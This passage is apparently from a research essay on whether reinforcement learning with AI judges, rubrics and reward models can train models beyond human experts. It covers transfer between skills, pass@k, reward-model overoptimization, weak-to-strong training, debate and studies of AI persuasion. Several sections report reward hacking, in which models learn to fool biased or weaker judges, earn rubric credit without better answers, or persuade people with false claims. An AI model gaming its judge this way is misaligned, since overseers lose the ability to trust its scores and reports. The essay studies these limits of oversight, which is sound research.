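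Findings on transfer in the opposite direction are more consistent. Hu and colleagues found that training on questions from subjects outside mathematics and code improved mathematics, even though it made the model slightly worse at those subjects. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) scores open-ended answers by comparing them with good reference answers. In its experiments, training on open-ended tasks alone also improved mathematical reasoning. Training on mathematics alone did little for open-ended tasks, with an average score of 22.6. Training on a mixture of the two scored 30.7 on open-ended tasks and 51.9 on mathematics, compared with 49.8 on mathematics for open-ended training alone.

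Hu and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because loosely structured reasoning contains the skills needed for structured reasoning. Another possibility is that the mathematical skill was there from the start and that almost any sensible training would have brought it out.

### New abilities, or old ones brought out?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RLVR only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, pass@1 should rise, but the original model should catch up when both get hundreds of attempts.

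Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem (pass@1) is 15.5%. With 256 attempts, it is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is about 96%. Suppose training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

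*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that standard RLVR often improves pass@1 without expanding the set of problems a model can solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrinks that set. An obvious reason is that when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. The 2026 paper argues that training on problems in a suitable order of difficulty can overcome this, because learning from problems it rarely solves then helps the model solve harder ones.

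*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines problems that a model can solve before training but not after. The problems most at risk are those the model sometimes gets right but more often gets wrong, and training can stop it from ever finding the right answer. The paper tests a method for protecting these problems, and most of the method's advantage came from keeping them solvable. The evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

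But a model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable for the first time, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When the researchers confined training updates to the hardest problems, the model's pass@256 on difficult tests rose above its level before this training.

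*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that RLVR changed what models wrote, but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. This covers only a narrow part of reasoning, so it doesn't establish whether larger models acquire new skills with longer training.

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the trained models still beat the original on the AIME problems with 32 attempts per problem. The model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 38.9% and the one trained on chat scored 36.7%, against 33.3% for the original. This looks like a small expansion of what the model can solve, though 32 attempts is far fewer than 256. On the 2026 exam alone, the original model overtook both.

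Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and another 4,000 prompts added less than three points. A model probably can't learn much new mathematics from 1,000 chat requests, so the quick gain suggests that training mostly brought out existing skill. By contrast, the win rate in conversation rose from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 61.2% with 5,000, although the larger set also meant more training.

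This matters for superintelligence because a method that only brings out existing skill is limited by what the model has already learned, mostly from human text. If training without checked answers improves a model's mathematics up to that limit, that is little evidence about whether it could go further. The finding that reward models can replace verifiers is therefore most reliable for skills that people have written about at length.

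On long tasks, though, it is harder to distinguish new ability from existing ability. A model that gets each of 100 stages right 90% of the time will complete the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per stage, it will succeed 37% of the time. In practice, the trained model can do something the original couldn't, although the change could also be described as merely choosing good answers more often, since the original had a tiny chance of success all along.

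### Do fuzzier skills follow the same curve?

Around the start of 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow scenario in which the gains from reasoning models stay limited to problems with clear right and wrong answers. In its fast scenario, developers successfully extend the same training to tasks without such answers. A reviewer, Julius Simonelli, asked how anyone could know that reasoning models weren't already improving on those tasks, since performance on them is by definition hard to measure. Much of the current disagreement is still about this question.

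Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) claims that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve so far, and that the curve hasn't started to flatten. This includes "squishier" capabilities, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that these squishier skills follow a different curve, with a lower plateau.

Two skills can improve at similar rates early on and still level off at different heights. Suppose, for example, that both start at 5 and grow at the same initial rate along S-shaped curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 60. After two years they might stand at 32 and 27, and noise could easily hide that gap. After four years they would stand at 81 and 53. A steep rise in a hard-to-check skill is therefore only weak evidence of where it will level off, though it is good evidence that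 the skill hasn't stalled yet.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it in coding sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, saving an engineer two or three days.

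That task was open-ended because nobody knew what was wrong, but once Claude had a fix, anyone could check whether the jobs still crashed. Tasks like this require a lot of judgement but end in a fairly clear result, so they are a poor test of whether AI is improving at tasks with unclear results. Also, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the company notes that changes in what staff ask for can affect the figures in the short term.

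The company's other test is closer to pure judgement. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

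Those moments favour the model, because the researcher had chosen badly in every one. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports that on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% on one and 20% on the other would do better than the researcher only 42% of the time overall. The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with people, and it shows improvement on choices that no program can check. Two measurements five months apart can't show whether that improvement is levelling off.

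The words "can measure" also limit the claim. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results. These include the evaluation group METR's benchmark, the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. In real jobs, the goal may change halfway through, the work depends on other people, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was any good. If AI were improving more slowly at that kind of work, these benchmarks would not show it.

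Even a perfectly measured improvement on open-ended tasks wouldn't prove that skills carried over from checkable ones. Developers now train models on open-ended tasks too, using rubrics and judges, so the improvement may come from direct practice. They also teach models specific skills in advance, such as browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. Dwarkesh argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that this would be pointless if the models were about to learn on the job by themselves.

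The small experiments suggest how both claims could be true. When Yin and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a verifier, conversational skill followed a separate curve with a lower plateau, as Ord says fuzzy skills do in general. But the same skill rose far past that plateau when the researchers changed what the models practiced and how it was scored. At least in that case, the height of the plateau depended on the training signal and was not a fixed property of conversation. Ord could still be right about frontier models if there is a limit to how well judges can assess fuzzy work.

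### Progress that pass-or-fail scoring hides

AI could be getting better at fuzzy tasks even if each new model's ideas still aren't good enough to use. People who use AI for research often conclude from such ideas that it isn't improving. But suppose a piece of work has to meet 14 requirements, and a model has a 70% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all 14 less than 1% of the time. If the chance for each rises to 95%, it will meet all 14 about half the time. Someone who checks only whether the result is usable will see no progress for years, then a sudden improvement.

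One researcher tested this by asking twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. The models had to write code to train the judge and to make the debaters plan their moves by searching through possible games.

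Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when scored as pass or fail, but the models had been improving against a list of 14 requirements since GPT-3.5. GPT-3 went off track almost immediately, while GPT-3.5 at least defined the image classifier correctly. o1 was the first to build a proper search and debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded.

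The list of 14 requirements would have been little use for training in 2023, when models' attempts were too poor for it to separate better from worse. It became informative only when models began to produce partly working code. A task can therefore look impossible to verify because current models are bad at it, then become a source of training scores as they improve. This is a problem for any permanent division of work into checkable and uncheckable kinds.

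One task with three attempts per model is weak evidence, and the checklist for this task could be based on a published answer. Nobody could write such a checklist for an original research idea before knowing whether the idea worked. Partial credit can also overstate how well a model did. One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate. An attempt with that error might meet nearly every requirement and still be worthless as an experiment about debate. Steady progress on a checklist also doesn't show whether models would plateau at a higher level of ability.

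Evaluators could test Anthropic's view against Ord's by giving successive models the same set of tasks that have no quick check, and having experts grade the work on a scale without knowing whether a model or a person did it. If Ord is right, these scores will flatten below the level of good professionals while coding scores keep rising. Such a test would be slow to organise for long tasks. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. An AI company could easily afford $800,000 for a hundred attempts, but it would also need to find experienced people who can spare a month.

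Separating transfer from direct practice would take a different experiment. A company would train two copies of a leading model, one only on checkable tasks and the other on judged work as well, then compare them in a field left out of both copies' training. If the copy trained only on checkable tasks did as well as the other, companies could put off finding ways to score work in every other field. If both copies did worse than a model that had practised in that field, Reed's premise about practice would hold for leading models.

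## Can a model learn to surpass those who judge it?

Judging is harder when training a model past expert level than when bringing it up to that level. To bring a model up to the standard of a good contract lawyer, a judge has to tell a good lawyer's draft from a worse one, and can use plenty of existing contracts for comparison. To take the model further, the judge has to pick the better of two drafts when both surpass anything the judge could write. In the formula from Motwani and colleagues, progress depends on how much more often than chance the judge picks the better answer. So a model stops improving where its judge does no better than chance, and this could happen below, at or above the standard of the judge's own work.

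A model can learn to surpass its judge. The story-writing model that Motwani and colleagues trained surpassed the frozen copy of itself that judged it, and the proof-writing model that Shao and colleagues trained beat the best human Putnam score. But the story-writing model was probably still far below good human writers, and mathematicians can follow many proofs that they wouldn't have found.

### Why judging can be easier than doing

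Writing a good story means searching through an enormous number of possible stories, while judging one means reading it. Motwani and colleagues call the difference the *generation-verification gap* and define it as

gap = average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own attempts − average quality of a single attempt

Suppose a model's stories average 0.5 in quality, and the ones it picks as the best of eight attempts average 0.6. The aim of training is then to close this gap of 0.1 by raising the average for all its stories to 0.6. In tests, a model with 8 billion parameters had a larger gap than one with 4 billion. If the gap keeps growing with size up to the leading models, stronger models will have more to gain from judging their own work, but results from two small models can't establish that it does.

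A gap at the start doesn't show how far repeated training can go. The model can't pick a story better than the best of its eight attempts, so the first round mostly makes its good attempts more common. The model can improve further only if the judge keeps ranking stories correctly as they become less like the ones it could rank at the start.

Judging work is no easier than doing it when the only way to check the work is to do it again. A reviewer can read a long safety report in a day, but to notice a hazard the report leaves out, the reviewer needs much the same knowledge as someone writing the list of hazards.

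*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a simpler example. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model in training correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave this answer 0.82 out of 1. The judge had to output yes or no without doing the sum, and a fluent solution with one slip looks much like a correct one. It would probably have done better with room to calculate, but then judging the answer would take about as much work as solving the problem.

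### Noise and bias

Suppose 11 judges each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote will be right about 92% of the time. A group of mediocre judges can therefore be much more accurate than any of its members, and so can a model that learns from all their votes.

Now suppose each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the judges share some of their mistakes. On a fifth of the pairs, every judge prefers the worse answer because it is longer and sounds more confident. On the other pairs, each judge is right 87.5% of the time. Eleven votes then raise the accuracy to just under 80%, and more votes can't raise it above 80%. The independent mistakes are *noise*, and the shared ones are *bias*. Copies of one AI model probably make many of the same mistakes when they vote, because they learned from the same data.

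Noise and bias also affect training differently. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent random error, where both follow a bell curve. For each extra point of score, true quality rises on average by

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, a model that gains two points of score gains one point of quality. Noise of this kind reduces the gain in quality, but raising the score never makes the work worse on average.

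Bias in the judge can make the model's work worse. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many answers, but a bias pushes the model the same way each time. Over thousands of attempts, a model is likely to produce some answers that the judge overrates, and training then makes their flaws more common. As a result, a judge that was wrong about a fifth of the original answers may be wrong about most of the later ones.

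### What happens when training goes too far

Gao and colleagues measured this effect, which they call *overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human judges, and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against those smaller models. True quality at first rose along with the small models' scores, but later fell while those scores kept rising.

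They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The simplest way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. In that case

gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how well the score tracks quality at the start, and β how quickly that tracking weakens as distance grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks at a distance of 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. A developer reaches that distance by picking the highest-scoring of about 1,400 answers, and picking from more makes the result worse. If a better judge halves β, quality peaks at twice the distance, with twice the gain. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes log d, and quality still rises and then falls.

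Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised true quality. Since simple noise can't make quality fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that the small reward models had some other kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

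If more comparisons help, a developer might hope to get past the peak by buying a great many of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show why this helps only slowly. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of those answers is on average no more than

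√(2 × ln(1 + 2M))

standard deviations above the mean. That is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as many judgements raise the limit by less than 40%. Even this is generous, because it assumes that every answer is relevant to every question.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human judges. Smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best quality these models could reach followed the predicted curve closely, and still followed a curve of the same shape when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. This supports the idea that a model can learn from very noisy judgements, as long as the mistakes are random.

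The bell curve describes the answers of one fixed starting model, so the slow curve may not rule out reaching superintelligence by collecting opinions. A developer could train the model towards its best answers, collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat, so that each round starts from a higher average. Aouad and colleagues leave this to future work. Repeating the process would help only if the judges could still rank the later answers.

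### Do better judges delay the fall?

Rubrics don't prevent overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an ordinary training run on medical questions in which a trusted measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better judge can delay the fall in answer quality. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a much stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) marked its answers against rubrics, and three leading AI models that played no part in the training then checked the marks. When the weak judge began to give credit for a medical criterion, all three models rejected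 that credit in 39% of cases early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, they rejected between 15% and 21% throughout.

On HealthBench, the medical test, the model with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show where its peak would have been.

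The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. For example, both judges often gave full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. This suggests that a vote among different AI judges would remove fewer errors than one might hope.

Training with the stronger judge also made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. When strong AI judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's. No judge could have fixed this by applying the rubric more carefully. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much credit for mentioning things. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the rising score on it could partly reflect the same fault.

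Wang studied grade-school arithmetic problems with known answers, but hid the answers from the judges. The table shows the results of training a model with half a billion parameters for 150 steps with three judges from the same family.

| Size of judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

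The better judges did less harm, but even the best one didn't make the model more accurate. Part of the reason is that this model was hard to improve, since training on the true answers didn't clearly help it either. A model three times the size gained 5.4 percentage points from training on the true answers, but no judge gave it a detectable improvement. The models were tiny, the training runs were short and the judges had no room to reason, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026.

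A judge can fail because it is bad or because the model has become better than it, and the difference matters for superintelligence. Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge marking the smaller of two models with a 7-billion-parameter judge marking the larger. The smaller judge had the bigger advantage over the model it marked, yet that model learned to fool it about three and a half times as fast. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a larger language model didn't overoptimise sooner than a smaller one against the same reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern of exploitation when they trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

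This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that developers can control the problem by improving the judge, even as the model grows. But nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Wang quotes Kenton and colleagues, who say that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model in training). Wang's one test with a smaller judge showed no sign of this, but that judge was about as good at arithmetic as the model, so it wasn't really weaker. On the way to superintelligence, the judge will normally be clearly less capable than the model.

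Developers could limit the damage by stopping training at the peak, if they can tell when they have reached it. Today they can use a stronger judge to detect it, but a company training the world's most capable model won't have one. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the true peak. It may not reveal a fault in the rubric, because the model would be learning that fault.

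### Code that passes the tests

Automatic tests have almost no noise, since a program that passes once will normally pass again, but they can still be very biased. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent that worked on real programming tasks from open-source projects maintained by experienced developers. Its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Reed cites a less extreme rejection rate of almost half.

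Maintainers care about things that tests seldom measure, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code and whether it fits the rest of the project. Running the same tests more often won't measure them. So programming, too, needs judges if the aim is to write better software than good engineers do. METR tested early-2025 models on a small set of tasks, and coding agents have improved a lot since. But a higher pass rate on tests wouldn't show that their code now meets maintainers' other standards.

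### Self-play

AlphaZero surpassed the best human players without any human judge. For each move, it searched ahead through many possible continuations, guided by a neural network, and usually found a better move than the network would have picked without searching. The program played against itself, and training taught the network to predict the moves that the search chose and who would win. The improved network then made later searches better. Within a day of training, AlphaZero was beating the leading programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

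Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, so the results stay informative. But it depends on exact rules, which let the program simulate any position with little computation. The rules also determine for certain who has won, so the program cannot get a loss counted as a win, however skilled it becomes.

Motwani and colleagues borrowed part of this idea when they scored each story by how many of the model's other stories it beat, so the competition gets harder as the model improves. But a judge decides which story wins, so a model can still succeed by writing what the judge overrates. Self-play in law or management would have the same weakness unless someone could write rules that settle which side did better.

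### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the judgements of a less capable one, which stands in for people supervising a superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 and measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score of the same student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

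Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 81% after learning from the teacher, and the same student would have got 90% after learning from correct answers. The student beat the teacher by 21 points out of a possible 30, so the share recovered is 70%. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would also get 60%, and the share recovered would be zero.

A model can surpass its teacher if it already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining and only needs to learn which task to do. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a method that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered far less of its full ability when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, which is worrying because reward models have to make this prediction.

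The method assumes that the student can't easily learn the teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes are hard to learn, but a capable student would soon learn to predict a consistent preference for confident answers. The method also brings out knowledge the student already has. A share of 100% would mean only that poor supervision had worked as well as perfect supervision, and nobody has perfect answers to train on for tasks beyond every human expert.

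### Debate

Debate is meant to make the judge's job easier. Two AIs argue for different answers, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. Each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them in a long argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and tested it with the digit-guessing game described earlier. The judge was right 59% of the time when given six random pixels, compared with 89% when the debaters chose the pixels.

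In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotes were genuine. In both experiments, the judge lacked information that the debaters could show in small, trustworthy pieces. A superhuman research plan might rest on concepts that the judge doesn't have, and quotations wouldn't supply them.

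Debate therefore assumes that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, and that the judge can follow the decisive step once someone points to it. This seems reasonable for a proof or a program, but less so for a business strategy, where two honest experts can disagree about the decisive step and only the outcome can show which of them is right.

### Amplification and distillation

An AI can usually give a better answer with more time, more attempts or several copies working together. Using these extra resources is called *amplification*. *Distillation* then trains a new model to give the better answer directly, and the developer can repeat both steps with the new model. Forethought sees this as a way to make training data of higher than human quality.

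If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of eleven independent votes is right 92% of the time. Suppose training on those majority verdicts produces a new judge that is right 85% of the time in a single vote. The majority of eleven independent votes from the new judge would be right 99.7% of the time. But if all the votes are wrong on the same fifth of the pairs, accuracy stays at or below 80% however many rounds the developer runs, and each new judge is trained to repeat those mistakes.

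AlphaZero, which trained on the results of its own search, is the clearest success of this kind, and the rules of the game corrected any shared mistakes. Shao and colleagues built a system closer to ordinary work, which retrained a judge of proofs on the results of its own repeated runs. The repeated runs worked because a single real fault can invalidate a proof, so only one of many runs has to find it. Nothing comparable helps when every run shares the same wrong idea of what makes a good business plan.

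This assumes that extra thinking keeps finding real improvements, and that these exceed the errors passed from one round to the next. Experiments, real outcomes and exact rules can supply the outside correction that extra thinking lacks. In a field with none of these, the developer has to hope that the judges' shared mistakes are small.

### Persuasion as a test case

AI already persuades people better than experts do in text conversations, even though persuasion has no answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned the partners at random and didn't tell participants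 whether theirs was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points above control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

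The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

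The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well for both people and AIs. The AI got superhuman results, but its arguments don't seem to have been better, word for word, than a good debater's.

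The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation.

### Training or general ability?

Hackenburg and colleagues used six commercial models without further training and told them to supply a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier trials, with 76,977 participants, that this instruction came from. Of the eight strategies compared in those trials, supplying information worked best, shifting opinions 2.3 points more than just telling the model to be persuasive. Measured outcomes therefore contributed to the later result by guiding the researchers' choice of prompt.

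The 2025 trials also tested whether training on outcomes helps. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and made a small one as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect, which fits the earlier finding that models learn more from scores than from copying good examples.

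For leading commercial models, the reward model added about 0.6 points, which is small compared with the AI's lead of 4 to 8 points over people in 2026. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade a simulated listener. The model improved but remained less persuasive than the leading models, which had no such training.

General ability, fast writing and a well-chosen prompt therefore explain the result better than training on persuasion outcomes. The contents of the companies' own training are uncertain, however. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in the 2025 trials, a larger gap than the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in computing power. The companies may have accidentally taught their models to be convincing, since people tend to prefer answers that convince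 them.

So AI can outperform experts at persuasion, even though persuasion has no answer key and the models weren't trained specifically for it. This counts against Reed's claim that models get good at most things only by practising them, though arguing in text is close to what language models already do. The result is weak evidence that judges can train a model to surpass them, because judges did little of the training here.

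Judges may also fail to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether listeners thought their partner, an AI or a person, had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the 2025 trials, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A model trained on how convincing people found its work could therefore learn to make more false claims, and asking more people wouldn't correct this because they would share the error. An opponent in a debate might expose the false claims, but the listeners in these experiments heard only one side.

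## Can slow real-world experience be replaced or gathered quickly?

The surest way to correct a biased judge is to wait for the real result. But many results take years, and no one can go back to the start and try something else. If AI needs such results to surpass people, more computing power won't produce them sooner. Developers would have to find a substitute or build AI that can learn from very little experience.

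### Checkable but not replayable

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that training needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a model can attempt them thousands of times in parallel from exactly the same start. For example, a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. Because the agents all start from the same position, comparing their results helps reveal which actions worked.

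New companies and election campaigns have clear results, but nobody can rerun them under the same conditions, because the market or the electorate will never be in quite the same state again. If an AI ran a winning campaign, it might be unclear whether the campaign succeeded through good advertising or because the other candidate was unpopular.

Running many copies of an AI solves part of this problem. Suppose 10% of new companies succeed with the usual strategy and 15% with a better one. A developer would need about 700 companies using each strategy to be fairly confident of detecting the difference. A developer with 1,400 companies could learn this in one round, which no human founder could do from experience.

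However, if success takes two years to show, a round of experiments takes two years whether it includes 1,400 companies or 14 million. If each round depends on the results of the last, five rounds take ten years, while five rounds of ten-minute software tests take less than an hour.

Early results can shorten the wait for real-world feedback if they predict later ones. A new company sees its first sales within weeks, and a campaign can poll voters every night, so both offer many chances to learn before the final outcome. But early results can mislead, as when a deep discount raises this month's sales but may bankrupt the company next year.

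People face the same waiting times, but some become very good at business or politics after only a few attempts. Dwarkesh concludes that AI also needs to learn from scarce and ambiguous experience, because in many fields no other kind exists.

### The evidence from computer use

Dwarkesh's main example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software and websites. The results are easy to check, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't, yet he thinks progress has been much slower than in coding. He thinks this is partly because agents can't easily practise. If a thousand agents tried the same purchase on Amazon, the company would detect and block them. He also notes that models train on much less good visual data than text, and that video quickly fills a model's context window.

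Progress on short tasks has been fast. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 464* that the best scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 30% in July 2025 to around 75% for recent models. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026 on the verified version of the test. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts, responding to an email that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. In June 2026, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

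The same agent had a partial score of 54.8%, which is the average share of checkpoints it passed. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. On the tasks it didn't finish, the agent's partial score averaged only about 43%, so it was usually far from completing them. An agent that finished a fifth of the tasks but made only occasional, unrelated slips would have passed about 94% of checkpoints.

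Later scores are higher, but harder to compare.

| Agent | Where the score comes from | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Run by the benchmark's creators | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Run by Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Second entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
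| GPT-6 Astra | Run by OpenAI on a subset of tasks | not given | 72.6% |

Agents are probably improving quickly on long tasks too, although they still fail most of them. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort, and even the lower completion figure is about 50% higher than the June record. The leaderboard doesn't explain why the two entries differ so much, and Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* page says that the June and August versions of the benchmark have different tasks and grading. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6% of tasks completed in June.

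It is unclear how much of agents' remaining weakness comes from a lack of practice on real websites. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents handled clicking and coding well, but they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps.

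In his 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. The GPT-5.5 result fits that view, but it covers one model, and newer models have done better. These are also general problems with long tasks, so they would affect coding projects too. Computer use therefore only modestly supports the claim that AI learns slowly where it can't replay the task.

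### Copies and simulations

OSWorld 2.0 avoids website blocks by using 31 custom-built websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. An agent can practise on such copies as often as its developer likes. So for ordinary software, the obstacle Dwarkesh describes is the cost of making copies.

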